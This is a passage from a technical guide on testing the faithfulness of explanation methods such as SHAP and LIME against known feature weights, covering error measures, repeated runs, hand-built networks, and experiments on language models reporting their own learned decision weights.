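TabularSHAP, which Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *XRL-Bench*, records the policy's states and actions, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the action from the state, and calculates SHAP values for the trees. Its main practical advantage is speed. In a basketball game with 520 state features, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while LIME took about 10 seconds.

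Xiong and colleagues also used TabularSHAP to find a fault in a fighting-game bot. The bot attacked twice before using a special skill, while expert players attack once. According to the explanation, the bot delayed the skill mainly because a feature marked it as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a programming bug and fixed it. An explanation of a surrogate can provide a useful lead, especially when engineers can check it. But TabularSHAP's trees learn from actions, and multiplying every Q-value by 10 wouldn't change any action, so the output can't show the size of the Q weights.

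SILVER uses SHAP values to build its surrogate. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method by Li, Siddique and Cao and extends it to more actions. The original method calculates a list of SHAP values for every state and sorts these lists into one cluster per action. It then finds points halfway between clusters, converts them back into states, and fits a linear regression to these boundary states. Each boundary clearly separates the actions when there are only two, but with more actions a point may be close to several clusters, so Qian and colleagues label each boundary state with the action the policy would take there. They also fit decision trees and logistic regressions.

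This corrects the action labels, but converting SHAP values back into states remains difficult. In a linear model, a feature with zero weight has a SHAP value of zero in every state, so its original value can't be recovered from the SHAP values. There may also be very few boundary states. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues obtained 36 boundary points, one for each pair of the game's nine actions, to fit models with 16 features. The resulting coefficients describe where the policy switches between actions, so they aren't directly comparable with Q weights.

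### A conversion procedure

These steps apply to a test against known Q weights.

1. Explain the predicted Q-value, using a model that has both the state and the action features as inputs. If the model has a separate output for each action, estimate the weights on the state features for each output, and recover the action weights by comparing outputs.
2. Use the feature scale on which the true weights apply. If the model or the explanation method works in standard deviations, divide each final weight by the feature's standard deviation on the original scale.
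3. Explain the policy's own model if possible. If a surrogate is necessary, train it on Q-values instead of actions, and measure how closely it reproduces them on new data.
4. At each time step, collect explanations from many sessions with different users. A user feature never changes within a session, so a single session can't provide a slope for it.
5. For SHAP, use the interventional version. Regress each feature's SHAP values on the feature's values, with a constant term, and record the slope with its sign.
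6. For LIME, turn off the bins and draw enough samples that repeated runs agree. Average the coefficients over the inputs at each time step, and repeat the calculation with several kernel widths.
7. Before explaining the opaque model, run the same code on a linear model whose coefficients are known. If it doesn't return those coefficients, fix the conversion first.
8. Record the converted weights before any normalization. If the comparison is only about choices, normalize the true weights and every method's weights in the same way.

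## Measuring distortion and counting clipped weights

Once the estimated weights are in the same units as the true ones, the researcher has to summarize the differences between them in a few numbers. In the interpretability test of Yi and colleagues, each method produces 90 weights, one for each of 15 features at each of 6 time steps. Two summaries of the same 90 weights can rank the methods in opposite orders.

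### Parameter gap and policy gap

For their performance test, Yi and colleagues use two measures. The parameter gap is the distance between the estimated and the true weights, combined over the T time steps:

parameter gap = √( (1/T) × Σ ‖estimated weights at step t − true weights at step t‖² )

Here ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all features. The formula averages over time steps but sums over features, so the gap grows with the number of features even if the typical error stays the same. An error of 0.15 on each of 15 weights gives a parameter gap of 0.58, and the same error on each of 72 weights gives 1.27. Dividing the gap by the square root of the number of features gives the typical error per weight.

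The policy gap compares predicted outcomes instead of weights:

policy gap = √( (1/T) × Σ (predicted outcome at step t − true outcome at step t)² )

Yi and colleagues ran the performance test five times and averaged the results. Gradient descent had the smallest parameter gap and least squares had the largest. The neural network had the smallest policy gap, followed closely by gradient descent and spectral cut-off. The neural network and the kernel method have no parameter gap because neither has a coefficient for each feature. A researcher could still calculate one from converted SHAP slopes, which would put the post-hoc explanations on the same scale as the linear models.

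The true weights in this test form a vector of length 1, so an explanation that gave every feature a weight of zero would have a parameter gap of exactly 1. Least squares probably did worse, because a standard error of about 0.2 on each of 72 weights implies a gap of about 1.7. The three filters have a gap of about 0.37 however long the log is, because there are too few users. Anyone who publishes a parameter gap should also give the gap for all-zero weights as a reference point.

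The policy gaps are harder to interpret. If the true outcomes include the simulator's random noise, a model with perfect weights has a policy gap of 0.577, and one that ignores every feature has a gap of 0.589. Getting every weight right would then improve the score by only 0.012. Without the noise, the gaps would be 0 and 0.118.

Yi and colleagues attribute the kernel method's modest results to the linear data, but the neural network is also nonlinear and ranked first on the same data. With such a weak signal, a network whose predictions hardly vary would do almost as well as perfect weights, so a small policy gap is little evidence that the network learned the weights.

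Despite its name, the policy gap measures prediction error and can fail to reflect a change of policy. In the first section's example, overestimating the weight on viewer activity by 0.5 raises both clips' scores by 0.40, so the prediction error is 0.40, but the policy still shows clip A. The error of 0.1 in the weight on newness puts the two scores off by only 0.02 and 0.09, or about 0.065 overall, but it makes the policy switch to clip B, which reduces finished clips by 0.05.

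In a simulator, the researcher can measure that loss directly by running the learned policy and the best policy on the same simulated viewers and subtracting the learned policy's total reward from the best policy's. Yi and colleagues' theory is about this lost reward, and they compare cumulative rewards on their two real datasets, so this measure would have suited the simulation too. Their bound also gives a reason to report prediction error, because the loss has to be small if the predicted Q-values are nearly exact in every situation. But a large prediction error doesn't imply a large loss, as the example with viewer activity shows.

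### How the clipped-weight count works

In the interpretability test, Yi and colleagues plot each method's weights over time next to a dashed line for the true weight. They also pool the weights of all methods, features and time steps, and call the top 5% and the bottom 5% "clipped feature weights". A method's score is the number of clipped weights that belong to it, and a lower score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

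The kernel method explained with SHAP had 18 clipped weights, the neural network explained with SHAP had 12, and the lasso had 11. Yi and colleagues conclude that their method is more stable and faithful than these three.

The number of clipped weights from the other two methods can be estimated from the set-up. The comparison names five methods: least squares, the lasso, the two SHAP explanations and "our algorithm". With 15 features and 6 steps, they produce a pool of 450 weights, about 45 of which must count as clipped whatever the methods do. The three reported counts add up to 41, which leaves about 4 for least squares and "our algorithm" together.

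That is a good result for both, including plain least squares, which had the largest parameter gap in the other test. But the paper's method has three variants, and the total would change if the pool included all of them. Seven methods would make 630 weights, of which 63 would count as clipped, leaving about 22 for least squares and the three variants. Since the lasso had the third-highest count, least squares could have at most 11 of these, leaving at least 11 for the variants. The singular "our algorithm" suggests a pool of five, but a paper that publishes such a count should always give the size of the pool and the count for every method in it.

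With five methods in the pool, each would have 9 clipped weights if clipping were spread evenly. If it were random, a method's count would usually be between 4 and 14, so 18 is unusually high but 12 and 11 are not. The real range is probably wider, because one method's weights come from the same log and tend to be wrong together. The neural network with SHAP and the lasso differ by only one weight out of 90, and Yi and colleagues mention five repeats for the two gaps but none for this count. Only the kernel method's count stands out, and even that depends on how they converted its SHAP values, since values in the wrong units can fill a whole tail of the pool.

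### What the count misses

A weight counts as clipped if it is unusual compared with the other methods' weights. The definition doesn't use the true weight, so the clipped weights may not be the ones that are wrong.

Suppose the true weight is 0.258 everywhere, as in the interpretability test, and two methods produce 90 weights each. Method A always gives 0.10. Method B's weights scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.15. The pool has 180 weights, so the 9 lowest and the 9 highest count as clipped.

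Method B will typically have about 13 weights below 0.10, so the 9 lowest weights in the pool all come from B. The 9 highest also come from B, since A never exceeds 0.10. B therefore has about 18 clipped weights and A has none. A looks perfect by the clipped-weight count, but it understates every weight by 61%. Its error is 0.158 every time, slightly larger than B's root mean square error of 0.15.

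The total number of clipped weights is also fixed, so one method can improve its count only if another method's count gets worse. Suppose we add a third method, C, whose weights scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of 1. The pool now has 270 weights, and 27 of them count as clipped. Nearly all of these belong to C, and B's count drops from 18 to zero without any change in B, so someone could improve a method's score by adding a worse method to the comparison.

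For the same reason, the count can't show progress. If every method's errors in the interpretability test shrank to a tenth of their size, the weights would stay in the same order and the same ones would count as clipped.

The count makes even less sense when the true weights differ. In the three-step environment specified earlier, the correct Q weights range from −0.4 on sensationalism to 1.75 on engagement, both at the first step. If several methods recovered every weight perfectly, those two correct weights would be the extremes of the pool and count as clipped. A researcher can avoid this by pooling the errors (estimated minus true) instead of the weights, but the total number of clipped values would still be fixed.

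The count of clipped weights is modestly useful when the true weights are equal and most methods' weights centre on them. It can then help locate the features and time steps where an explanation deviates most, which are sensible places to start looking for a cause. In the plots of Yi and colleagues, readers can also check each marked weight against the dashed line. But the number of marks alone measures how extreme a method's weights are relative to those of other methods, so measuring faithfulness still requires comparing the weights with the true ones.

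### Measures that use the true weights

The next table compares methods A and B on several measures. In the formulas, e is an estimated weight and w is the true weight. The figures for B are approximate values for a typical run, and the cosine, SIM and KL divergence are for the 15 weights of one time step.

| Measure | Formula | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | square root of the average of (e − w)² | 0.158 | 0.150 |
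| Average signed error | average of e − w | −0.158 | 0 |
| Share off by more than 0.1 | number of such weights / number of weights | 100% | 50% |
| Share off by more than 0.2 | number of such weights / number of weights | 0% | 18% |
| Sign agreement | weights with the correct sign / weights with w ≠ 0 | 100% | 96% |
| Cosine | Σ(e × w) / √(Σe² × Σw²) | 1 | 0.87 |
| Rank correlation | correlation between the ranks of e and the ranks of w | undefined | undefined |
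| SIM | Σ of the smaller of e's share and w's share | 1 | 0.8 |
| KL divergence | Σ w's share × log(w's share / e's share) | 0 | 0.2 |

The signed error shows whether a method is consistently wrong in one direction or varies around the truth. The mean squared error is the square of the average signed error plus the variance of the errors. A's error comes entirely from the first term and B's from the second, so averaging B's weights over many logs would bring them close to the truth, while averaging A's would still give 0.10. Researchers should calculate the signed error separately for each feature and time step before averaging, because otherwise an overestimate of one feature can cancel an underestimate of another.

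The share of weights outside a fixed tolerance is the closest replacement for the clipped-weight count. Both measure how many weights are bad, but the share compares each weight with its true value, and every method can score zero. The result depends heavily on the tolerance. A is much worse than B with a tolerance of 0.1 and much better with 0.2. The researcher should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, preferably based on how large an error would matter. In the example with the two clips, the scores differ by 0.05 and the clips' newness differs by 0.7, so overestimating the weight on newness by more than 0.05 / 0.7, or about 0.07, changes the recommendation. Without such a calculation, it is better to report the share for several tolerances.

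Many readers first want to know whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and sign agreement measures how often the method gets this right. It doesn't apply to features with a true weight of zero. For those, the researcher can report the average absolute estimate, or the share of estimates outside the tolerance, to show how much importance the method wrongly assigns to them.

The cosine compares the proportions of two lists of weights and ignores their overall size. It is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are proportional with all signs reversed. It therefore suits weights inferred from choices but, like normalizing, does not detect uniform shrinkage, which is why A scores 1.

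The cosine can also stay high despite a serious error in a small weight. In the three-step environment, the true Q weights at the first step are 1.75 for engagement, 0.5 for topic match, −0.4 for sensationalism, and 0 for the other two features. Suppose an explanation gets every weight right except sensationalism, which it reports as +0.4. A reader would conclude that sensational clips help the session when they harm it. The cosine is still 0.91, because engagement dominates the sum. Rank correlation on the signed weights falls to 0.68, and the signs agree for only two of the three nonzero weights.

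SIM and KL divergence compare how two sets of weights divide the total importance among features. SIM adds up the overlap between the two sets of shares and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the shares are identical. KL divergence is 0 for identical shares and has no upper limit. To use either measure on signed weights, the researcher takes absolute values and divides each by their sum. Both measures therefore give a perfect score to any explanation whose absolute weights are proportional to the true ones, even if its signs are wrong. They suit explanations that only rate how important each feature is.

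Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used both to score explanations of an image classifier that identifies bird silhouettes, and the two measures ranked LIME very differently. LIME had the lowest SIM of six methods, at 0.29, while the best methods reached 0.38. But it had the best KL divergence, at 1.22, while four of the others were near 1.9. It also came first on a third score, which tests whether important pixels stand out from randomly chosen ones. The researchers attribute this to LIME's image segments, which separate the bird from the background. LIME gives the background little importance but divides the rest poorly among the parts of the bird.

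KL divergence penalizes an explanation especially heavily for missing an important feature. Suppose two features each account for half of the true importance and an explanation gives all of it to the first. SIM is 0.5, but the KL divergence is infinite because the formula divides by the share the explanation gives the second feature, which is zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to that share, but the score then depends on the constant. It is about 2.8 if the constant is 0.001 and about 10.8 if it is a ten-billionth. Anyone comparing KL divergences from different studies needs to check that the studies used the same constant.

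### Equal weights and weights chosen by hand

Rank correlation is undefined for both A and B because the true weights are all equal. A correlation divides by the spread of each list, and the ranks of 15 equal weights have no spread. Software may return an error, a missing value or zero, and averaging those zeros with other results would be a mistake. Breaking the ties by column order would be worse, because the score would then depend on how the file was laid out.

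Equal true weights also favour any method that evens out its weights. In the interpretability test of Yi and colleagues, giving every feature the same positive weight would score perfectly on cosine, SIM and KL divergence. It would also produce no clipped weights if the other methods' weights scattered widely enough on both sides. In the three-step environment, equal weights on all five features at the first step would produce a cosine of only 0.44 and a SIM of 0.54.

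The test can't rule out that the paper's method did well only because it evens out the weights. In the earlier example, all three filters did better when newness and popularity deserved equal weight, so a researcher should run each method on equal and unequal weights and report the results separately.

Some benchmarks come with a ranking of features but no weights. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation method called ILLUME and tested it on three of the synthetic datasets by Cortez and Embrechts, which give only an order of importance for their four features. That order is enough to compute a rank correlation, but cosine similarity requires numerical weights, so Piaggesi and colleagues set them by hand, using (4, 2, 1, 0) for one dataset and (3, 3, 1, 0) for the other two.

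The first choice is easy to defend, since 4, 2 and 1 are in the same proportions as the coefficients 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in that dataset's formula. In general, however, many lists fit the same ranking. For example, (4, 3, 2, 0) puts the features in the same order as (4, 2, 1, 0), and the cosine between the two lists is 0.97. Whichever list the researcher chose as the answer, an explanation that matched it would score 1 and an explanation that gave the other list would score 0.97. Small differences in cosine against a list chosen by hand therefore don't show which explanation is better.

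Piaggesi and colleagues report both rank correlation and cosine similarity, and the two don't always agree. For an ensemble of decision trees on one of the datasets with the answer (3, 3, 1, 0), SHAP had a higher rank correlation than LIME (0.16 against 0.08) but a lower cosine (0.14 against 0.26). Both methods did poorly, and these results don't firmly establish which did worse. When a benchmark provides only a ranking, rank correlation should be the main result, and the researcher should recalculate the cosine with several lists of numbers that fit the ranking.

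### How many repeats, and how to report them

In a single simulator run, part of any difference between methods is due to chance. To find out how much, the researcher has to generate a new log, retrain the models and explain them again, several times. Rerunning only LIME on the same network would show how much LIME's sampling varies, but not how much the network varies between repeats. If the conclusion is meant to apply to more than one environment, each repeat should also draw new users, clips and true weights.

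The 90 weights from one run aren't 90 independent repeats, because they come from the same log and errors at late steps carry over to earlier ones. Similarly, a standard deviation over test cases doesn't describe the uncertainty about a method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give a SIM of 0.380 ± 0.430 for integrated gradients, where 0.430 is the standard deviation over 470 held-out images. The standard error of that average is about 0.02, but it applies to one trained network, and a newly trained network could give a different average.

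All methods should use the same log in each run. The researcher can then subtract one method's score from another's within each run, which removes the luck they share. Suppose the differences in parameter gap over five runs are 0.02, 0.05, −0.01, 0.04 and 0.03. Their average is 0.026 and their standard deviation is 0.023. The 95% confidence interval is

average ± t × standard deviation / √(number of runs)

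where t is 2.78 for five runs. The interval goes from −0.003 to 0.055, so the second method may not be better at all. With 20 runs and the same average and spread, t would be 2.09 and the interval would go from 0.015 to 0.037.

Five runs, the number Yi and colleagues used, are therefore enough only when the differences are large compared with their spread. For the interval to exclude zero, the average difference has to exceed 1.24 standard deviations with five runs, but only 0.47 with 20. A cruder check is to count how often one method wins. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five runs about 6% of the time, so five wins out of five wouldn't meet the usual 5% standard. Six out of six would meet it, because that would happen only about 3% of the time.

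To plan the number of runs, a researcher can do ten first and calculate the standard deviation of the difference. The number needed is then roughly

(2 × standard deviation / desired margin)²

With a standard deviation of 0.023 and a desired margin of ±0.005, this gives about 85 runs. Doing that many runs is easy for linear models but can be impractical for opaque ones. In Yi and colleagues' performance test, the kernel method took about 177 times as long to train as the lasso. If there is time for only a few runs of the opaque models, the researcher should use a wider margin and describe small differences as unresolved.

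Comparing many methods requires extra caution, because five methods form ten pairs and one of those pairs may differ by chance. To address this, Piaggesi and colleagues ranked the methods for each dataset and model, using 18 real datasets. They first tested whether the average ranks differed, then used a second test that accounts for the number of pairs. The same procedure works for a set of different simulators. It gives the order of the methods but not the size of their errors, so the results should also report the errors.

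### A recommended set of measures

For a simulator with known Q weights, the following measures cover the main kinds of error.

| Question | Measure | Details to report |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the errors? | Parameter gap, and the same error per weight | The gap of an all-zero list, and the gap at each time step |
| Are the weights consistently too high or too low? | Average signed error for each feature and step | The standard deviation over runs |
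| How often is a weight badly wrong? | Share outside a tolerance | How and when the researcher chose the tolerance |
| Are the directions right? | Sign agreement for features with nonzero weights | The features with the wrong sign |
| Does the method invent importance? | Average absolute estimate for features with zero weight | The number of such features |
| Are the features in the right order? | Rank correlation, if the true weights differ | How the calculation treats ties |
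| Do the errors affect decisions? | Lost reward | The prediction error without noise |

The researcher should report each measure as an average over runs with a confidence interval, and compare methods using paired differences. The cosine can replace the parameter gap if the scale of the weights is arbitrary. SIM or KL divergence is needed only if the explanation gives importance without a sign. A plot of estimated and true weights at each step is always worth including, and marking the clipped weights on it can help readers find the extreme values.

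## Separating the model's error from the explanation's error

Comparing an explanation with the true weights shows how large its error is, but not where the error arose. To find that out, the researcher also needs the model weight, the one the trained model actually uses. The total error then splits into two parts:

estimated − true = (model − true) + (estimated − model)

The first bracket is the model's error, which arises in training, and the second is the explanation's error. Suppose the true weight on newness is 0.26, a network has learned 0.20, and SHAP gives 0.21. Then

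−0.05 = −0.06 + 0.01

Nearly all of the error comes from the model, so a better explanation method wouldn't help. A perfect method would give 0.20, which is even further from the true weight. The researcher should improve the training instead, for example by generating a longer log or weakening the penalty on large weights.

When there are many weights, researchers usually average the squared errors, and squares don't add up so simply:

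average (estimated − true)² = average (model − true)² + average (estimated − model)² + 2 × average (model − true) × (estimated − model)

For the single weight above, this gives 0.0025 = 0.0036 + 0.0001 − 0.0012. The last term is negative because SHAP's error happens to offset part of the network's. Giving the model's share of the total as a percentage would be misleading here, since 0.0036 is 144% of 0.0025, so it is better to report all three terms.

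### Crossing models with explanation methods

In their interpretability test, Yi and colleagues explain the linear models with the models' own coefficients and the opaque models with SHAP. The two groups differ in both the model and the explanation method, so a difference in their errors could come from either. A crossed design separates the two sources by explaining every model both ways. The researcher also applies SHAP to the linear model, and measures the network's own slopes by changing its inputs slightly.

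The next table gives two hypothetical outcomes when the true weight is 0.26.

| Model and method | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear model, SHAP slope | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Network, measured slope | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Network, SHAP slope | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In case 1, the network has learned the wrong weight, and SHAP's estimate of that learned weight is almost correct. In case 2, the network has learned the weight as well as the linear model has, and SHAP understates it by 0.04 for both models. The top and bottom rows show 0.25 and 0.21 in both cases, so someone who saw only those rows might wrongly conclude that SHAP distorts the weights in case 1.

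Applying SHAP to the linear model takes little extra work, because the same run also checks the conversion from SHAP values to weights. But a good result there is weak evidence that SHAP works on a network, because interventional SHAP should recover a linear model's coefficients whenever the code is right. Adding the network's measured slopes is therefore more informative.

To measure a slope at one input, the researcher raises the feature by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the outputs:

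slope = (output with the feature at x + h − output with the feature at x − h) / 2h

Averaging the slope over many viewers and clips gives one model weight per feature. If the model consists of decision trees, the step shouldn't be too small, because their output changes in jumps and a tiny step would usually give a slope of zero.

If the model's output is curved, its average slope can differ from a correct SHAP slope. Suppose a feature takes all values between −1 and 1 equally often and the output is the feature cubed. The average slope is 1.0, but regressing perfect SHAP values on the feature gives a slope of 0.6, because the two summaries weight the flat middle and the steep ends of the curve differently. The researcher can avoid this gap, which isn't an error in SHAP, by comparing the SHAP slope with the coefficient from the regression on independent features described earlier. The local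 slopes are still useful for checking explanations of individual cases.

### Why the changed inputs should resemble the training data

A network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data can be almost arbitrary, and an intervention can easily produce such inputs. The simulator of Yi and colleagues rescales the features of every case so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose a network has learned to compute

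(weighted sum of the features) × (sum of the squared features)

The second factor is 1 for every case in the log, so the network's predictions exactly match those of a linear model with the correct weights of 0.258. Raising one feature while holding the others fixed pushes the second factor above 1, which makes the output rise too much. With 15 features that average zero and vary independently, the measured slopes would average 0.29 instead of 0.26. The researcher would record a model error of 13%, even though the network predicts perfectly on every case it will ever receive.

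The remedy is to change the raw feature, rescale all 15 features again, and regress the change in the output on the changes in the rescaled features. Both inputs in each pair are then valid, and the regression returns 0.258. Interventional SHAP can also create invalid inputs, but adding rescaling to it is harder.

Researchers have two established ways around the problem. They can set the network's parameters by hand, so that they know its behaviour on every input, or they can design the training data to include the kinds of changed input that the measurement needs.

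### Setting the network's parameters by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) took the first approach. They began with an actual case of the problem Agarwal and colleagues describe, in which an accurate model doesn't follow the intended rule. In one of their datasets, the correct features were objects in the centre and at the edge of an image, but a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

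Their main environment contains images with patches of several colours, and the task is to find the colour that covers the most pixels. They programmed a network to do this by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. The detector uses the ordinary building block ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For whole numbers,

ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5)

is 1 if x is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise. When x is 7, for example, it is 3 − 2 = 1. Subtracting the same expression for "greater than 5" leaves 1 only when x is exactly 5. Three detectors of this kind, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognize one colour. One of the finished networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image network.

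Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and Zhang and colleagues know whether each one raises or lowers a given colour's score. They graded explanations with F1, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that matter with the share of important pixels that the method highlights. A method needed an F1 of at least 0.5 out of 1 to pass.

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when it was scored on the size of each pixel's contribution alone and failed when the sign was included. It found the relevant pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. LIME's result depended on which program divided the image into segments, and it failed with one of the three tested. Integrated gradients passed when its baseline image had the true background colour, a very dark grey (20 in each colour channel), and failed with the usual black baseline (0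 in each channel).

In these cases the explanation was wrong about a network whose workings were fully known, so training can't account for the error. Failing on one programmed network proves that a method isn't reliable for all networks of that type, but passing on one doesn't prove that it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they tested only image tasks and older network designs.

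Zhang and colleagues also used the environment to examine tests that can be run without knowing the correct answer. An insertion test, for example, adds pixels in the order an explanation ranks them and records how quickly the network's output rises. They ranked several explanation methods by this test and by agreement with the known answer, and the rank correlation was 0.42. When they gave the network extra channels that respond erratically to colours outside the original images, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02. For a similar test that deletes pixels, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

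For the three-step environment specified earlier, programming a network is simple, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x. Ten ReLU units, two for each of the five features, can reproduce the Q weights for the first step exactly. The part for engagement would be

1.75 × ReLU(engagement) − 1.75 × ReLU(−engagement)

The model's error is then zero, so any deviation from the known feature weights comes from the explanation method or the conversion. Such a network is a good first test, but it is much tidier than anything training produces, so explanation methods also need to be tested on trained networks.

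### Removing parts of simulated birds

The alternative is to keep a trained network and make its behaviour measurable. FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset of computer-generated birds with six parts (beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body). Each of its 50 classes combines these parts differently. To find the correct importance of the wings, the researchers remove them from the picture, fill in the background, and record how much the network's output for that class changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so wingless birds aren't new to the network.

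Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this method to three other types of data. They turned the colour pictures into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 classes because some birds had differed only in colour. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the bird's centre, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. For tabular data, they used the formula with three sine terms described earlier and lowered one feature by a hundredth of its range.

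They tested nine explanation methods, but only LIME and KernelSHAP on all three types. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature combinations. RISE hides random parts of the input many times and averages the results. Gradient uses the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in the input, and DeepLIFT traces the difference from a baseline input back through the network. T-SHAP applies SHAP to stretches of a time series, which it chooses in one of two ways. LORE builds a decision tree around one input. The scores below are averages of SIM, which measures the overlap between the estimated and the correct shares of importance, where 1 is perfect.

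| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | | 0.42 | |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | | 0.39 | |
| LORE | | | 0.78 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliably accurate across data types. The table supports that, but some of the differences it shows come from how the test was set up.

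Gradient's score of 0.98 on tabular data follows almost directly from the definition of the correct answer, because lowering a feature by a hundredth of its range and recording the change in the output is nearly the same as calculating the gradient. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead compared each input with a baseline of zero, so they measured what a feature contributes over its whole distance from zero. In the earlier example where x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0.01, x₁ contributes 0.5 to the formula's sum and x₃ only 0.002, although the sum is far more sensitive to a small decrease in x₃. Even an exact measure of contribution would therefore score badly as a measure of sensitivity, and vice versa.

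Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP scored near zero on time series because it treated every point of the outline as an independent feature, although neighbouring points move together. To save computing time, they also compared each series with a few typical examples instead of a larger background dataset. T-SHAP, which groups neighbouring points, did far better, so KernelSHAP's low score is weak evidence against Shapley values in general.

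The time-series classifier had the lowest F1 of the three models, at 0.63, compared with 0.89 for silhouettes and 0.98 for tabular data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because they score explanations against the model's own behaviour. A more serious problem is that removing a bird's wings shortens its outline, which may move later points to earlier positions in the sequence. A change in the output could then come partly from this shift. Measuring distances from the original centre keeps the distances comparable but doesn't by itself keep the positions aligned.

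Removing one part at a time can also miss importance that several parts share. If a network can recognize a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing just one doesn't change the output, so both get an importance score of zero. SHAP would divide the credit between them because it also considers cases where both are hidden. The researcher can check for this by removing pairs of parts.

### Asking a language model for its weights

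Researchers can also get an explanation from a language model by asking it how heavily it weighed each feature. They can compare its answer with the true weight and the model weight, as they would any other estimated weight.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this check on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 agents, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. The agent always prefers the option with the higher weighted sum.

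Suppose Macbeth's weights include −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise identical. Condo A is at 0.9 of the range for floor area and 0.5 for ceiling height, so it scores −54 + 40 = −14. Condo B is at 0.3 and 0.4, so it scores −18 + 32 = 14. Macbeth prefers Condo B, which is smaller and has a lower ceiling, and this is hard to guess from common sense.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models, training them further on 50 choices per agent, or 5,000 examples. The examples never included the weights. The researchers then asked each model for 50 new choices per agent and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider a choice but report only how heavily it weighed each attribute, and they averaged its answers to ten such prompts per agent. Because the models never made choices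 and reported weights in the same conversation, they couldn't infer the weights from their own choices.

The experiment has all three quantities from the error split. The target weight is the true weight, the learned weight is the model weight, and the reported weight is the estimated weight.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
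| Learned weights and the reports of the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned and reported weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Most of the error here is in the explanation, since the models learned the agents' preferences well but reported them only moderately well. A correlation of 0.54 means the learned weights account for about 29% of the variation in the reports. The 95% intervals for the two models, 0.47 to 0.62 and 0.42 to 0.59, are clearly above zero. Before fine-tuning, the models could only use common sense, and their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights.

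Some of the mismatch may come from the logistic regression, which had only 50 choices per agent. If the regression's noise is unrelated to the other weights, it lowers the target and report correlations by the same factor. The target correlation is still 0.84, so without this noise the report correlation for GPT-4o would be at most 0.54 / 0.84, or 0.64. For GPT-4o-mini the limit is 0.57. Even at these limits, neither model reported its weights accurately.

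In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on accurate reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. They note that the highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights in this kind of decision is about 0.80.

That training used the target weights as the correct answers, not the learned ones. The researchers chose them because the learned weights still contained traces of common-sense preferences, and they didn't want to reward the models for describing those. But this choice limits what the scores can establish, because a model that recited the target weights perfectly and had no information about its own deviations from them would score 0.84 or 0.87, higher than either model achieved. A sharper analysis would look only at the attributes where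 the learned and target weights differ, and check which one the model's report is closer to.

The third experiment uses no target weights. Plunkett and colleagues created 100 new agents and decision types, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. They gave the models no examples of the agents' choices, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas about what each agent would prefer. The researchers estimated the weights from 100 choices per agent and compared them with the weights the models reported, before and after training the models on accurate reports for the original agents. With training, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

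This is good evidence that the training did more than help the models recall particular numbers. It is weaker evidence that the models have access to their own workings, because the new weights aren't random. A model that prefers a cheaper cereal can correctly report a negative weight on price simply because most people prefer lower prices. The training may also have taught the models to express such common-sense judgments more accurately on the −100 to 100 scale. Comparing the reports with those of a different model would show how much common sense can explain.

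### Whether an accurate report is introspection

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on an agent's choices may also have taught the models to describe that agent's preferences correctly without inspecting how they make decisions. The experiments also covered only one kind of decision process, a choice between options with several attributes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result more favourably. It relates the result to an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a model learned to take risks only through a fixed vector added to its internal activations and could still describe itself as risk-seeking. According to the paper, this suggests that the model's self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

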